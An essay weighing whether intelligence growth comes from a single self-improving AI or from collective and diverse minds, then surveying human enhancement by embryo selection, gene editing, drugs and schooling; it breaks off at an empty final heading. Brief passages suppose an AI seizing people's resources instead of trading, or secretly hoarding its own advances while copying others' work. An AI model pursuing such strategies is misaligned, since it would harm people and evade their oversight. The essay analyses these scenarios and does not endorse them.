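
In *Engineering Utopia*, a 2008 conference paper, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued that a young AI would gain more by trading with the wider economy than by rebuilding itself. For example, an AI that is good at writing software could spend a year trying to design a better processor, or it could sell software and buy the processors that the whole chip industry has spent the year improving.

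The economic principle behind this is comparative advantage, which holds even when one side is better at everything. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, she uses half the energy she would have needed to make the hamburgers herself. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers instead of 20 to make the video.

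In the same example, the AI could make 500 videos if it took the person's 10,000 joules. Trading with people is better for the AI than ignoring them, but not necessarily better than taking their resources. Trade with people might also end. *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, which cites Hall, argues that sufficiently numerous and advanced AI systems would absorb human technology and then trade only among themselves. In that case a new economy of machines, rather than a single mind, would leave humans behind.

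Hall's case is persuasive for a young AI, because a new AI can't match the chip industry. Yudkowsky also expects a self-improving AI to earn money and rent processors before it builds any. But an AI that trades can still use what it buys to redesign itself. As long as it has to buy, its growth depends partly on how fast its suppliers improve.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding reaches a similar conclusion in his 2016 book *Reflections on Intelligence*. He distinguishes intelligence as the mental abilities of one brain or program from intelligence as the general ability to achieve goals. People's ability to achieve goals comes from an enormous range of tools, most of which do no thinking. He therefore expects this ability to grow across the economy as tools improve one another, and he doubts that software that thinks better could replace the other tools. His distinction reveals a weak step in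 some arguments for an intelligence explosion, which go from showing that a machine could become better at designing minds to concluding that it would be better at everything.

### Earlier leaps and larger groups

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single giant mind that lifts itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization, not from better individual brains. Language made cumulative culture possible. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions that outlived their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, and in that sense the system he worked in was more intelligent than he was.

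Evans and colleagues see AI as the next step in this sequence. Language models learned from the record of people communicating, and they report that even a single reasoning model does better when it simulates a debate. An AI agent can now make copies of itself, give each a part of the task and combine the results. They expect intelligence to grow the way a city does, as billions of people work with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of these agents.

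Their historical examples support their view less than they suggest. They say primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups. But the work they cite, Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, links group size to the size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, so brains and groups grew together. Language also required brains that could learn it. Writing and bureaucracy are better examples because both spread among people whose brains had hardly changed.

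Evans and colleagues predict that AI will be plural and social if it follows the path of earlier transitions. But it might not, because no earlier society contained agents that could copy themselves and merge the results, and an owner might keep a very large group of such agents to itself.

### How far the human record applies to machines

A short post by Econlib (2013) on the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate sides with Hanson, arguing from precedent that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. That is usually true, but none of the billions of people who have lived could copy or edit their own brains. Their failure to redesign their minds is good evidence that nobody can do it without those abilities, but hardly any evidence about a mind that has them.

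Yudkowsky made the same point more generally in the 2008 debate, arguing that a trend is a poor guide to the future once its causes change. The number of components on a chip doubled regularly for decades, but that rate depended partly on how fast human engineers think, so it may not hold after machines take over the engineering.

How far the human record applies to a self-improving program depends on why people improve mostly through one another. Part of the explanation is limits that a program escapes, such as slow communication and a brain that nobody can edit. But people also depend on one another because nobody has time to try everything, and because most ideas need testing with equipment that others make. A program would face these constraints too, though it might test ideas with fewer resources. Benthall argues that a self-improving system would need faster hardware and better data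 more than better algorithms, so he expects many systems to compete for those resources instead of one controlling everything.

Hanson grants that AI's ability to change its own design would be new, but he argues that dozens of new factors have come and gone over the past few million years, and growth has sharply accelerated only three times. He concludes that one more factor is unlikely to set off an explosion unless there is a specific reason to think it unusually powerful. That is a reasonable starting point, but the ability to redesign the system that does the designing is a fairly good candidate for such a reason.

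Ord lists some small early examples of AI helping to improve AI. It has found better ways to train neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the kind of calculation that takes up most of a neural network's work. No person has done anything comparable for the human brain. But *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) says that no AI design had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement on its own, and that human researchers had come up with every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. The record of AI systems is more relevant here than the history of human brains, but it covers only a few years and stops in December 2025.

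A mathematical argument would apply to machines regardless of what humans have done. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) measures an agent's intelligence by how large a computable ordinal it knows. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity, and the computable ones are those whose order a program can work out. Suppose a machine designs another, knows the new machine's entire program and knows that everything the new machine knows is true. The designer can then use all the ordinals the new machine knows to define a larger one. The designer therefore knows a larger ordinal than the new machine does, so it cannot build a machine more intelligent than itself.

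According to the paper, an intelligence explosion might still be possible if several designers collaborate, which would count in favor of groups. But the paper's proof applies only to designers who can vouch for everything their creation knows, and AI developers can't. For example, AlphaGo Zero's designers could not have checked its moves in advance, and it plays Go far better than they do.

Chiang and Chollet argue that a lone mind could not improve itself explosively. Hanson needs only the weaker claim that it would fall behind the rest of the world. Suppose one isolated AI doubles its capability every year, while the rest of the world, with AI systems that share their discoveries, doubles its own every nine months. The isolated AI would be growing explosively by any past standard, but it would still fall further behind every year.

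Yudkowsky's replies work well against the stronger claim, because he only has to show that Chollet has not ruled out an explosion. They are much less effective against the weaker claim. In the MIRI reply, he says it matters little to him whether a system is one agent or 100, as long as it pursues its goals coherently. But a coherent group of 100 agents might well beat any single researcher or company and still be slower than a world full of similar groups that learn from one another.

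A lone mind might still get ahead without discovering more than everyone else, because it can learn from others while keeping its own work secret. If the rest of the world publishes 1,000 useful improvements a year and a secretive AI finds 50 more, the AI has 1,050 to use and everyone else has 1,000. But about 95 percent of the AI's progress would come from other people's work, and if they stopped publishing, it would have only its own 50 a year.

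## The case that a mind needs others who think differently

A mind that could copy everyone else's discoveries might still fail to see its own mistakes. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people find their mistakes largely by listening to those who disagree with them. Anyone who silences an opinion assumes he can't be wrong about it, yet every age has held beliefs that later ages thought absurd. The silenced opinion might be wholly or partly true. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to defend the truth against it forget why they believe the truth. Mill thought experience alone could not correct people, because they have to discuss it before they know what it shows.

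Karl Popper applied a similar idea to science in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought scientists were as biased as anyone else, and that science is objective only because they criticize one another. He imagined Robinson Crusoe alone on his island with laboratories and an observatory, writing papers that happen to agree with those of scientists elsewhere. Popper did not count this as science, because nobody else could check Crusoe's results or correct his prejudices.

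Crusoe might not notice how his own reaction time affects his observations. Astronomers used to time a star by eye as it crossed a wire in the telescope, and each was consistently early or late by a fraction of a second. They discovered this because their results disagreed. Popper conceded that Crusoe could conceivably discover his own error too, but Crusoe would have no one else's results to alert him. He could also find it with an automatic timer, if he had some reason to build one.

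Disagreement between observers reveals only what they do differently. If all the astronomers had been late by the same amount, their results would have agreed. The philosopher Helen Longino argues in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that observations support a theory only with the help of background assumptions. Anthropologists who assumed that hunting by men drove human evolution interpreted early stone tools as hunting equipment. Others, who thought women's gathering mattered more, interpreted the same stones as tools for digging up and preparing plants. If everybody in a field makes the same assumption, nobody thinks to question it, so useful criticism has to come from people who assume something else. Longino adds that critics must share some standards with the people they criticize, or neither side would have a reason to accept what the other says.

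### Reasoning alone and reasoning in groups

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber gave this old idea a psychological basis in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). They propose that reasoning evolved for argument, to help people persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. If so, someone who reasons alone will tend to collect arguments for what he already believes and stop at the first one that sounds good enough. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to reason poorly alone and much better with others who disagree, because each side then looks for its own arguments and tests the other side's.

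Supporters of this view cite an experiment in *Collaborative Reasoning* by David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998), which used a puzzle called the Wason selection task. In the usual version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people pick E and 4, or just E. Moshman and Geil gave the task to 143 college students, 32 of them working alone and the others in 20 groups of five or six. Only 9 percent of the individuals solved it, but 75 percent of the groups did.

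Members who could solve the puzzle alone probably explain only part of the groups' success. If 9 percent of students can solve it alone, only about 40 percent of groups this size would include such a student. Even if those students always persuaded their groups, they would account for only a little over half of the groups' success. The estimate is rough, since just three of the 32 individuals got the answer right, but the gap is large. The puzzle also suits groups, because anyone who sees the answer can show the others why it is right. On a question where nobody can do that, the group might adopt the most confident member's answer instead.

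*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), a later paper by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues, suggests that people examine an argument properly only when they think someone else made it. Participants gave arguments for their answers to some reasoning problems, then judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, though one was their own. Among those who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when it was wrong. So one thing critics give people is a motive to look for faults they could find themselves, and a mind built differently might not need others for that.

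### Hong and Page's theorem

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) tried to show mathematically that high ability can't make up for a lack of diversity. Their paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describes problem solvers that differ in how they represent a problem and how they search for an answer. Each solver starts from some answer and keeps improving it until the solver gets stuck. Another solver then takes over, and the group stops when no member can improve the answer further.

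Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example with four possible answers. The table assigns them 25, 50, 75 and 100 points and shows which answer each solver or team reaches from each starting point.

| | Start at 25 | Start at 50 | Start at 75 | Start at 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
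| Solver 2 | 25 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 68.75 |
| Solver 3 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 68.75 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 81.25 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, but a million copies of it would still average 75, because they would all get stuck in the same place. Solvers 2 and 3 together average 81.25, which contradicts Romaniega's claim that no team can beat Solver 1 here without including it.

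The theorem needs several conditions:

- All solvers value the answers in the same way, exactly one answer is best, and no two answers have the same value.
- No solver ever makes an answer worse, and a second attempt by the same solver adds nothing to the first.
- No solver finds the best answer from every starting point.
- Whenever the group has not yet found the best answer, at least one of the available solvers can improve on what it has.
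- One solver has a higher average than all the others.
- There are unlimited copies of every solver.

Hong and Page prove that under these conditions, with probability one, there are two numbers, N and a smaller N₁, such that a team of N₁ solvers picked at random will outperform a team of the N₁ individually best solvers from a random group of N. They summarize this as "diversity trumps ability".

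The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that the theorem's conditions nearly assume its conclusion. She illustrates the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. If someone rolls the die 50 times and adds a copy of the matching solver to the team after each roll, the team will almost certainly include all six. If they roll it 10,000 times and keep the best 50 solvers, they will almost certainly have 50 copies of the single best one. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers with just one of them, and its conditions already guarantee that all of them together find the best answer and that the one sometimes doesn't.

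Page has applied the theorem to choosing 200 employees from thousands of applicants. Thompson replies that it doesn't apply to hiring, since an employer can't hire the same applicant 50 times. People with the same skills can also divide up a job. Ten human painters would probably paint different walls, but the theorem treats ten copies of a house-painting algorithm as if they would all paint the same one.

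Thompson also found that the original theorem was false, because Hong and Page had left out the condition that no two answers have the same value. Without it, solvers can move back and forth between two equally good answers and never reach the best one. Daniel Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls her criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and says she doesn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. Kuehn thinks a simple rule for breaking ties repairs the theorem, but Romaniega points out that such a rule only chooses between the tied answers and does not help anyone find a better one. Assuming that some solver can always improve the answer does repair the theorem.

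Every theorem follows from its conditions, but anyone who doubts that minds need one another would reject the conditions of this one. It assumes that every solver gets permanently stuck somewhere, that it can't learn another solver's method, and that somebody else can always help. Romaniega also builds his result into his conditions when he proves an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity". He gives the diverse group one member who makes one answer worse, and he ends the discussion when two members keep reversing each other.

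### When varied methods help

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues regard a computer experiment in Hong and Page's paper as better support for Hong and Page's claim than the theorem. They repeated the experiment with 2,000 possible answers arranged in a loop, each with a random score from 1 to 100. Each of the 1,320 possible solvers has three step sizes between 1 and 12. It tries them in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher score, and stops when none does. Over 1,000 random loops, a team of the nine best solvers averaged 92.53, while a team of nine picked at random averaged 94.82. The random team won 97.6 percent of the time.

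The best solvers lose because they are too alike. On one loop, the top nine together had only five of the twelve step sizes, and all nine had 4 and 12. Nine solvers picked at random would together have about eleven on average, so the group would have more ways to continue when one solver gets stuck.

Thompson credits randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. When she built the most diverse teams possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than a typical random team. Daniel Singer defends the role of diversity in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), and argues that the dispute shows a need to define and measure diversity more clearly. Hong and Page's measure compares two solvers position by position, so it rates one with steps 1, 2, 3 and another with steps 3, 1, 2 as completely different, even though both use the same steps. Grim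 and colleagues instead chose teams with as many different step sizes as possible, and these did significantly better than random teams, which is a good answer to Thompson on this point.

But the result depends heavily on the problem. On a random loop, the score of one answer gives no clue to the scores of its neighbors, and a solver that does well on one loop has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues think "luckiest" describes such a solver better than "expert". They then set random scores only at intervals and filled the gaps with straight slopes, so that neighboring answers had similar scores, just as a small change to a good engine usually produces another good engine. Once the intervals averaged more than four places, the nine best solvers beat the nine random ones, though only slightly. Solvers that did well once on these smoother loops also tended to do well again. Random teams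 regained the lead when Grim and colleagues allowed a much wider range of step sizes.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, however, concludes from its own replication that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show whether or when diversity beats ability. Evidence from people is mixed. In a study described in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity beat ability when participants guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same participants worked on an abstract statistical problem.

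The step sizes in the computer experiment don't have to belong to different minds. A single solver with all twelve would get stuck only where a team with all twelve gets stuck. Thompson points out that a better program would check all 2,000 answers. The experiment is therefore evidence that a variety of methods helps, but it is evidence for groups only if one mind can't learn all the methods itself.

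### Page's identity

Page also argues for diversity with an identity about estimates, meaning an equation that holds whatever the numbers are. It measures error by squaring the distance between a guess and the true value. Call the true value θ, any one guess s, and the average of all the guesses c. The distance from a guess to the truth has two parts:

s − θ = (s − c) + (c − θ)

Squaring both sides gives:

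(s − θ)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)²

The next step is to average this over all the guesses. The middle term disappears, because the amounts by which guesses exceed their average exactly balance the amounts by which others fall short of it. What remains is the average individual error on the left, and on the right the average of (s − c)², which Page calls diversity, plus the error of the group's average guess. Rearranged, this is Page's identity:

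collective error = average individual error − diversity

Suppose the true value is 50 and three people guess 44, 52 and 60. Their average guess is 52, which is off by 2, so the collective squared error is 4. Their individual squared errors are 36, 4 and 100, which average 46.67. The guesses are 8, 0 and 8 away from their own average, which gives a diversity of (64 + 0 + 64)/3, or 42.67. Subtracting the diversity from the average individual error gives 4, the same as the collective error.

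Since diversity is never negative, a group's average guess is never worse than its members are on average. Adding diversity doesn't always help, though, because changing the diversity of a set of guesses means changing the guesses, which usually changes the individual errors too. In the table, the second and third rows each differ from the first by one guess.

| Guesses | Average individual error | Diversity | Collective error |
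|---|---|---|---|
| 44, 52, 60 | 46.67 | 42.67 | 4 |
| 38, 52, 60 | 82.67 | 82.67 | 0 |
| 44, 52, 72 | 174.67 | 138.67 | 36 |

Diversity rises in both cases. Lowering 44 to 38 makes the group exactly right, because the one guess below the truth is now off by 12, as much as the two above it combined. Raising 60 to 72 makes the collective error nine times as large, and the group then does much worse than its best member, who guessed 52. Romaniega criticizes Page for claiming in a lecture that a large collective error requires low diversity, a claim the last row contradicts. But Romaniega also notes that Page gets this right in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where Page writes that picking the most diverse group would make no sense.

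The identity also holds for three guesses by one person, so it can't show that a mind needs other minds. It does show that averaging works well when errors fall on both sides of the truth. Errors may be more likely to fall on both sides when the guesses come from different people than when they come from one person guessing repeatedly or many copies of one AI model, but only observation can show how much more likely.

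### Must a lone mind stall?

The claim that a mind needs others who think differently can mean that they help it advance faster (the weak thesis) or that any mind, however able, must eventually stop advancing without them (the strong thesis).

The evidence for the weak thesis is fairly good, at least for humans. Students solved the selection task far more often in groups, and astronomers discovered their reaction times by comparing results. But more contact is not always better, because people who share everything may end up knowing the same things. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated networks of problem solvers and found that mixing solvers of different abilities worked best at every stage. Grouping solvers with similar knowledge, however, worked better in the long run because it preserved differences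 across the network.

These arguments don't establish the strong thesis, because Hong and Page assume that a lone solver gets stuck, and Popper allows that Crusoe might find his own error. Francis Heylighen comes closer to a general argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that an agent can't gain a much broader understanding of the world than its existing data allow just by working on itself. Reflection can correct mistakes and deepen insights, but with diminishing returns, because the agent has to test its ideas against the world. For example, no system, however intelligent, could predict exactly who will commit a crime and when, since nobody has data on the passing feelings and circumstances that lead to it.

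Heylighen is persuasive about facts that nobody has recorded. But he accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance in areas such as chess and theorem proving, and that neural networks may find patterns in existing data that people have missed. A mind might therefore make a lot of progress before it needed new data. It would then need contact with the world, but not necessarily with other minds. Heylighen connects the two by claiming that no AI system could gather meaningful data on its own, because that takes physical interaction guided by experience, intuition and values. This claim is weaker, since an AI system that ran its own laboratory might learn from its experiments much as a human scientist does.

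A lone mind might also supply its own critics. Mill thought that when nobody disputes an important truth, people should imagine opponents and give them the best arguments a skillful devil's advocate could invent. But he also thought people should hear objections from those who really believe them, because others rarely present them at full strength. The participants who rejected their own arguments suggest that he was right to worry, since they criticized those arguments well only when they were deceived into thinking someone else had made them.

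AI models may be able to argue with themselves more easily. In experiments that Evans and colleagues describe, models rewarded only for accurate answers began to produce more internal debate, with questions and corrections from different viewpoints, although nobody had trained them to do this. When the researchers encouraged such debate, the models became more accurate on hard problems, which is good evidence that one system can produce useful dissent. But the models had learned from the writing of a great many people, so they did not have to invent all these viewpoints. The training also depended on someone or something outside the model to determine which answers were right.

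The strong thesis may be more plausible for humanity as a whole. If all people share an assumption because of how human brains work, no human critic will question it, and exposing it might take a different kind of mind. Nobody can give a current example, because naming the assumption would require having noticed it. But people have overcome at least one shared limitation without help from a different kind of mind. Human eyes normally can't see ultraviolet light, but Johann Ritter discovered it in 1801 when silver chloride darkened just beyond the violet end of the spectrum. Limits on thought may be harder to get around than limits on sight, because somebody still has to understand what an instrument detects.

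## The case for enhancing human minds instead

If all human minds share a blind spot, people whose minds work better or differently might be able to find it. Methods of producing such people range from schooling to choosing or editing embryos. Those who prefer enhancing people to building smarter machines usually give two reasons. The first is that an enhanced person would grow up in a family, speak a human language and live under the same laws as everyone else, so human values and institutions would stay in place while ability rose. The second is that enhancement might add new kinds of thinker, who could notice what everyone else overlooks.

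These reasons pull against each other. A person different enough to see what nobody else can see may also want different things.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make the argument about values in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe nobody can currently solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably want what its makers intend. An AI clever enough to solve it would already be dangerous, and people could not check its answer. Humans, however, come "pre-aligned", because even the smartest share the basic social motives of the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for researchers a step or two beyond Einstein or von Neumann, who would notice when they were rationalizing and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

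The case for enhancing human minds depends on a guess about what extra intelligence would do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein found general relativity with very little evidence to guide him. But he also spent his last decades on a unified field theory that never worked. If he could not tell his good ideas from his bad ones, someone slightly smarter might not be able to either.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect enhanced humans to keep up with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they compare the attempt to building a cyborg horse with 1908 technology to race a Model T. Their plan therefore starts with shutting down the companies that build the most advanced AI, which would give enhanced researchers years or decades to work. They concede that people could reasonably fear a power grab by a team of engineered geniuses. In response, they propose enhancing people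 slowly, starting with visibly altruistic ones, and putting them in a well-designed institution.

Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes a harsher charge in its title. Eugenics was the attempt to improve a population by controlling who had children, and it led to forced sterilization and mass murder. The comparison is strongest where a government or a project decides who will be born, and weaker where parents choose among their own embryos, although even they would use a ranking that someone else designed.

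In his 2014 book, Bostrom was more skeptical about how far enhancement could go. He thought it was feasible, and that repeated embryo selection might eventually produce people more capable than anyone alive. But he expected machines to go much further, since a brain has to fit inside a skull and its cells signal slowly. He also thought enhanced people would speed up AI research along with everything else, which is a problem for anyone who wants enhancement instead of AI.

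### Choosing among embryos

Some American companies already let parents choose among embryos by predicted intelligence. The process has five steps:

1. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. No common genetic difference matters much by itself, so the researchers look for thousands that tend to go with slightly higher or lower results.
2. They combine these differences into a polygenic score, a weighted count that predicts how well a person will do.
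3. A couple goes through in vitro fertilization (IVF). Doctors give the woman hormones, remove several eggs and fertilize them. A typical cycle produces about five usable embryos.
4. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and calculates a score.
5. Doctors implant the embryo with the highest score. If it does not lead to a birth, they try the next one.

The expected gain, compared with implanting one of the embryos at random, is a simple product:

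gain = m × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the predicted IQs among one couple's embryos, and m is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of m is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 3.24 for 1,000.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates the IQ gain from embryo selection in an idealized case. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, the estimate uses a standard deviation of 7.5 points. With 10 embryos, the expected gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 IQ points, which the post compares to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

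A spread of 7.5 points requires a very good predictor. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, and siblings differ genetically only half as much as unrelated people do, if the difference is measured as variance (the square of the standard deviation). If a score captures a share p of the variance in IQ, then:

s = 15 × √(p/2)

For s to be 7.5, p has to be 50 percent. *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) tested a real score on 919 young Greek men and found a p of 4.3 percent, which makes s about 2.2 points. The researchers then simulated the embryos of 500 randomly matched couples. Choosing the best of 10 embryos raised predicted IQ by about 3 points on average, and choosing the best of 5 by about 2.5.

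Scores have improved since then, but people disagree about how much. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a blog post whose author declares conflicts of interest, reports that Herasight, a company that began selling its tests in 2025, expects a gain of six IQ points from selecting among five embryos. By the formula, Herasight's score would have to capture about 24 percent of the variance in IQ to produce that gain. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a large study of siblings to put the limit for any score of this type at 14 percent. The table applies the formula to each of these figures.

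| Basis | Share of IQ variance captured | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues' score | 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Limit in *Science fictions* | 14% | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Implied by Herasight's claim | 24% | 6.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom's ideal case | 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

Noisy tests could explain much of the gap between Herasight's estimate and its critic's. Suppose 40 percent of the variance in people's results on a short test is noise, for instance because some of them slept badly. A score that explains 14 percent of the variance in results would then explain about 23 percent of the variance in underlying ability, which is what parents care about. At that accuracy, choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos would gain nearly six points.

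Scores also look better than they are because researchers usually test them on unrelated people. In those tests, scores partly pick up a family's ancestry or the home its parents provide, both of which embryos of the same couple share. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that scores can explain up to 18 percent of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes. But *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* describes a study in which about half of their predictive power came from differences between families. If a score explained the full 18 percent among embryos, the best of five would gain 5.2 points. If it explained half of that, the gain would be 3.7. A fair estimate for 2026 is therefore around 4 to 6 points from five embryos, for couples of European ancestry. *Questions and answers on our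 paper*, from Carmi Lab, which produced the 2019 estimate, notes that the scores work considerably worse in other populations.

Having many more embryos would help surprisingly little. Going from 10 to 1,000 about doubles the best embryo's expected score, from 1.54 to 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Karavani and colleagues give a factor of 1.7 because they used a simplified formula.

Individual results also vary widely around the average. Karavani and colleagues calculate that even when researchers know the parents' IQs, a child's IQ can easily turn out 24 to 27 points above or below the prediction. They also looked at real families with 10 children on average. The child with the highest genetic score for height grew up to be the tallest in only a quarter of these families, even though genetic scores predict height much more accurately than IQ.

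Losses during IVF reduce the gain further, since the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, modeled these losses for two groups of patients. With the best score available in 2016, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

The main medical worry is that parents may unknowingly select for something harmful. Carmi Lab points out that genes associated with higher IQ are also associated with anorexia and autism. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* replies that parents whose child got into Harvard would not be upset to hear that this slightly raised her risk of anorexia. That is a good answer for small, known risks, but it does not address unknown ones, and nobody has yet followed a group of selected children into adulthood.

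People can buy this kind of embryo screening in 2026, but *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care and that professional societies have warned it is not ready. Live Science (2026) reports that Britain, Germany and France have banned it, with some loopholes.

### Many generations in a dish

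A single round of selection can only pick the best of the embryos that one couple produces. Iterated embryo selection would get around this limit by breeding the embryos with one another. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes Shulman and Bostrom's description of the process, in which a laboratory would pick the best embryos, take stem cells from them and turn those cells into sperm and eggs in six months or less. It would then combine these into new embryos and start again.

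Five rounds would take about two and a half years. If each added 11.5 IQ points, the total gain would be about 58, enough to raise someone from an expected IQ of 100 to a higher score than almost anyone alive. If each added 3 points, the total would be only 15. Both totals are probably too high, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs.

Nobody can yet do this with human cells. *Iterated embryo selection*, an EA Forum glossary entry, names making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells as the main obstacle. The same technique would help with ordinary selection, since a couple could then choose among hundreds of embryos, but *What embryo selection can't do (yet)* describes creating embryos from stem cells as highly experimental.

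The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *In vitro eugenics* (2013) examines this practice, the deliberate breeding of human beings in a laboratory. Shulman and Bostrom themselves warn of inbreeding. To avoid it, a laboratory would need many donors or would have to use part of its selection to remove harmful genes. The children might then be less closely related to their parents and more closely related to one another.

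The prediction could also fail. Researchers build a score using data from ordinary people, few of whom are far from the average. Adding up thousands of small genetic effects predicts differences within that group moderately well, but it may be badly wrong for a combination of genes that no living person has.

### Editing genes

Editing could give an embryo a genetic variant that neither parent has, but it requires more knowledge of genes than selecting an embryo does. DNA passes to children in long stretches, so a variant with no effect on intelligence can predict intelligence just as well as the useful variant it usually sits beside. Parents who select an embryo with the first variant will usually get the useful one too, but inserting only the first would not change the child's intelligence.

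Each useful variant also adds very little. If an average edit added a tenth of an IQ point, a laboratory would need 100 correct edits to gain 10 points, and each edit risks damaging the DNA elsewhere. An error in an embryo would reach every cell in the child's body and could pass to the child's descendants.

A Chinese scientist announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, but he had tried to change only one gene, to protect the children from HIV. Researchers have not measured any gain in intelligence from editing human embryos. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a survey of ways to change inherited DNA, lists repeated editing of many genes among the methods that seem plausible within two decades. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly tells SynBioBeta, in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, that editing many genes at once "may be quite a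 few years away". His company sells embryo selection, so he has some reason to downplay a competing method, but the technical obstacles are real.

Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Doctors can already do it for some diseases, and in 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disorder by correcting a gene in his liver. The brain is a much harder target because the editing tools would have to reach many cells in an organ that doctors cannot replace if something goes wrong. Some variants that affect intelligence probably also act before birth, while the brain is forming, so changing them in an adult might have no effect. No one has shown that gene editing can make a healthy adult smarter.

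### Drugs and schooling

Stimulants increase the activity of brain chemicals that support attention and wakefulness. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of many trials. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by about 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear overall effect. On an IQ scale these gains would amount to 2 or 3 points, though the trials measured abilities such as memory and attention rather than IQ. The effect ends when the drug wears off.

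Even that may overstate the benefit for research. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults either a stimulant or a placebo, then asked them to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. Participants worked harder on the drugs but made worse choices. The drugs also carry the usual risks, including lost sleep, raised blood pressure and dependence.

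Bostrom doubts that any chemical could make a healthy person dramatically smarter. If a small change in brain chemistry could do that without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. But he has also pointed out that a safe drug making each of the world's 10 million scientists 1 percent more productive would be worth about as much as 100,000 more scientists.

There is better evidence that education raises intelligence than there is for any drug. The effect of education is hard to measure because people who do well on tests tend to stay in school longer. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) reviews studies that allow for this, such as studies of reforms that forced pupils to stay in school longer. Across more than 600,000 people, each additional year of schooling raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points. An extra year of school may therefore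 raise IQ as much as choosing the best of five embryos.

Average IQ scores also rose by roughly 3 points per decade in many countries during much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Schooling, nutrition and better health probably all contributed. Nobody knows how much of the rise reflects greater ability rather than practice with the kinds of puzzles used in the tests, and scores have since leveled off or fallen in some rich countries. More schooling also leaves less time for research, since a scientist who studies for another five years starts five years later.

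### Wires in the brain

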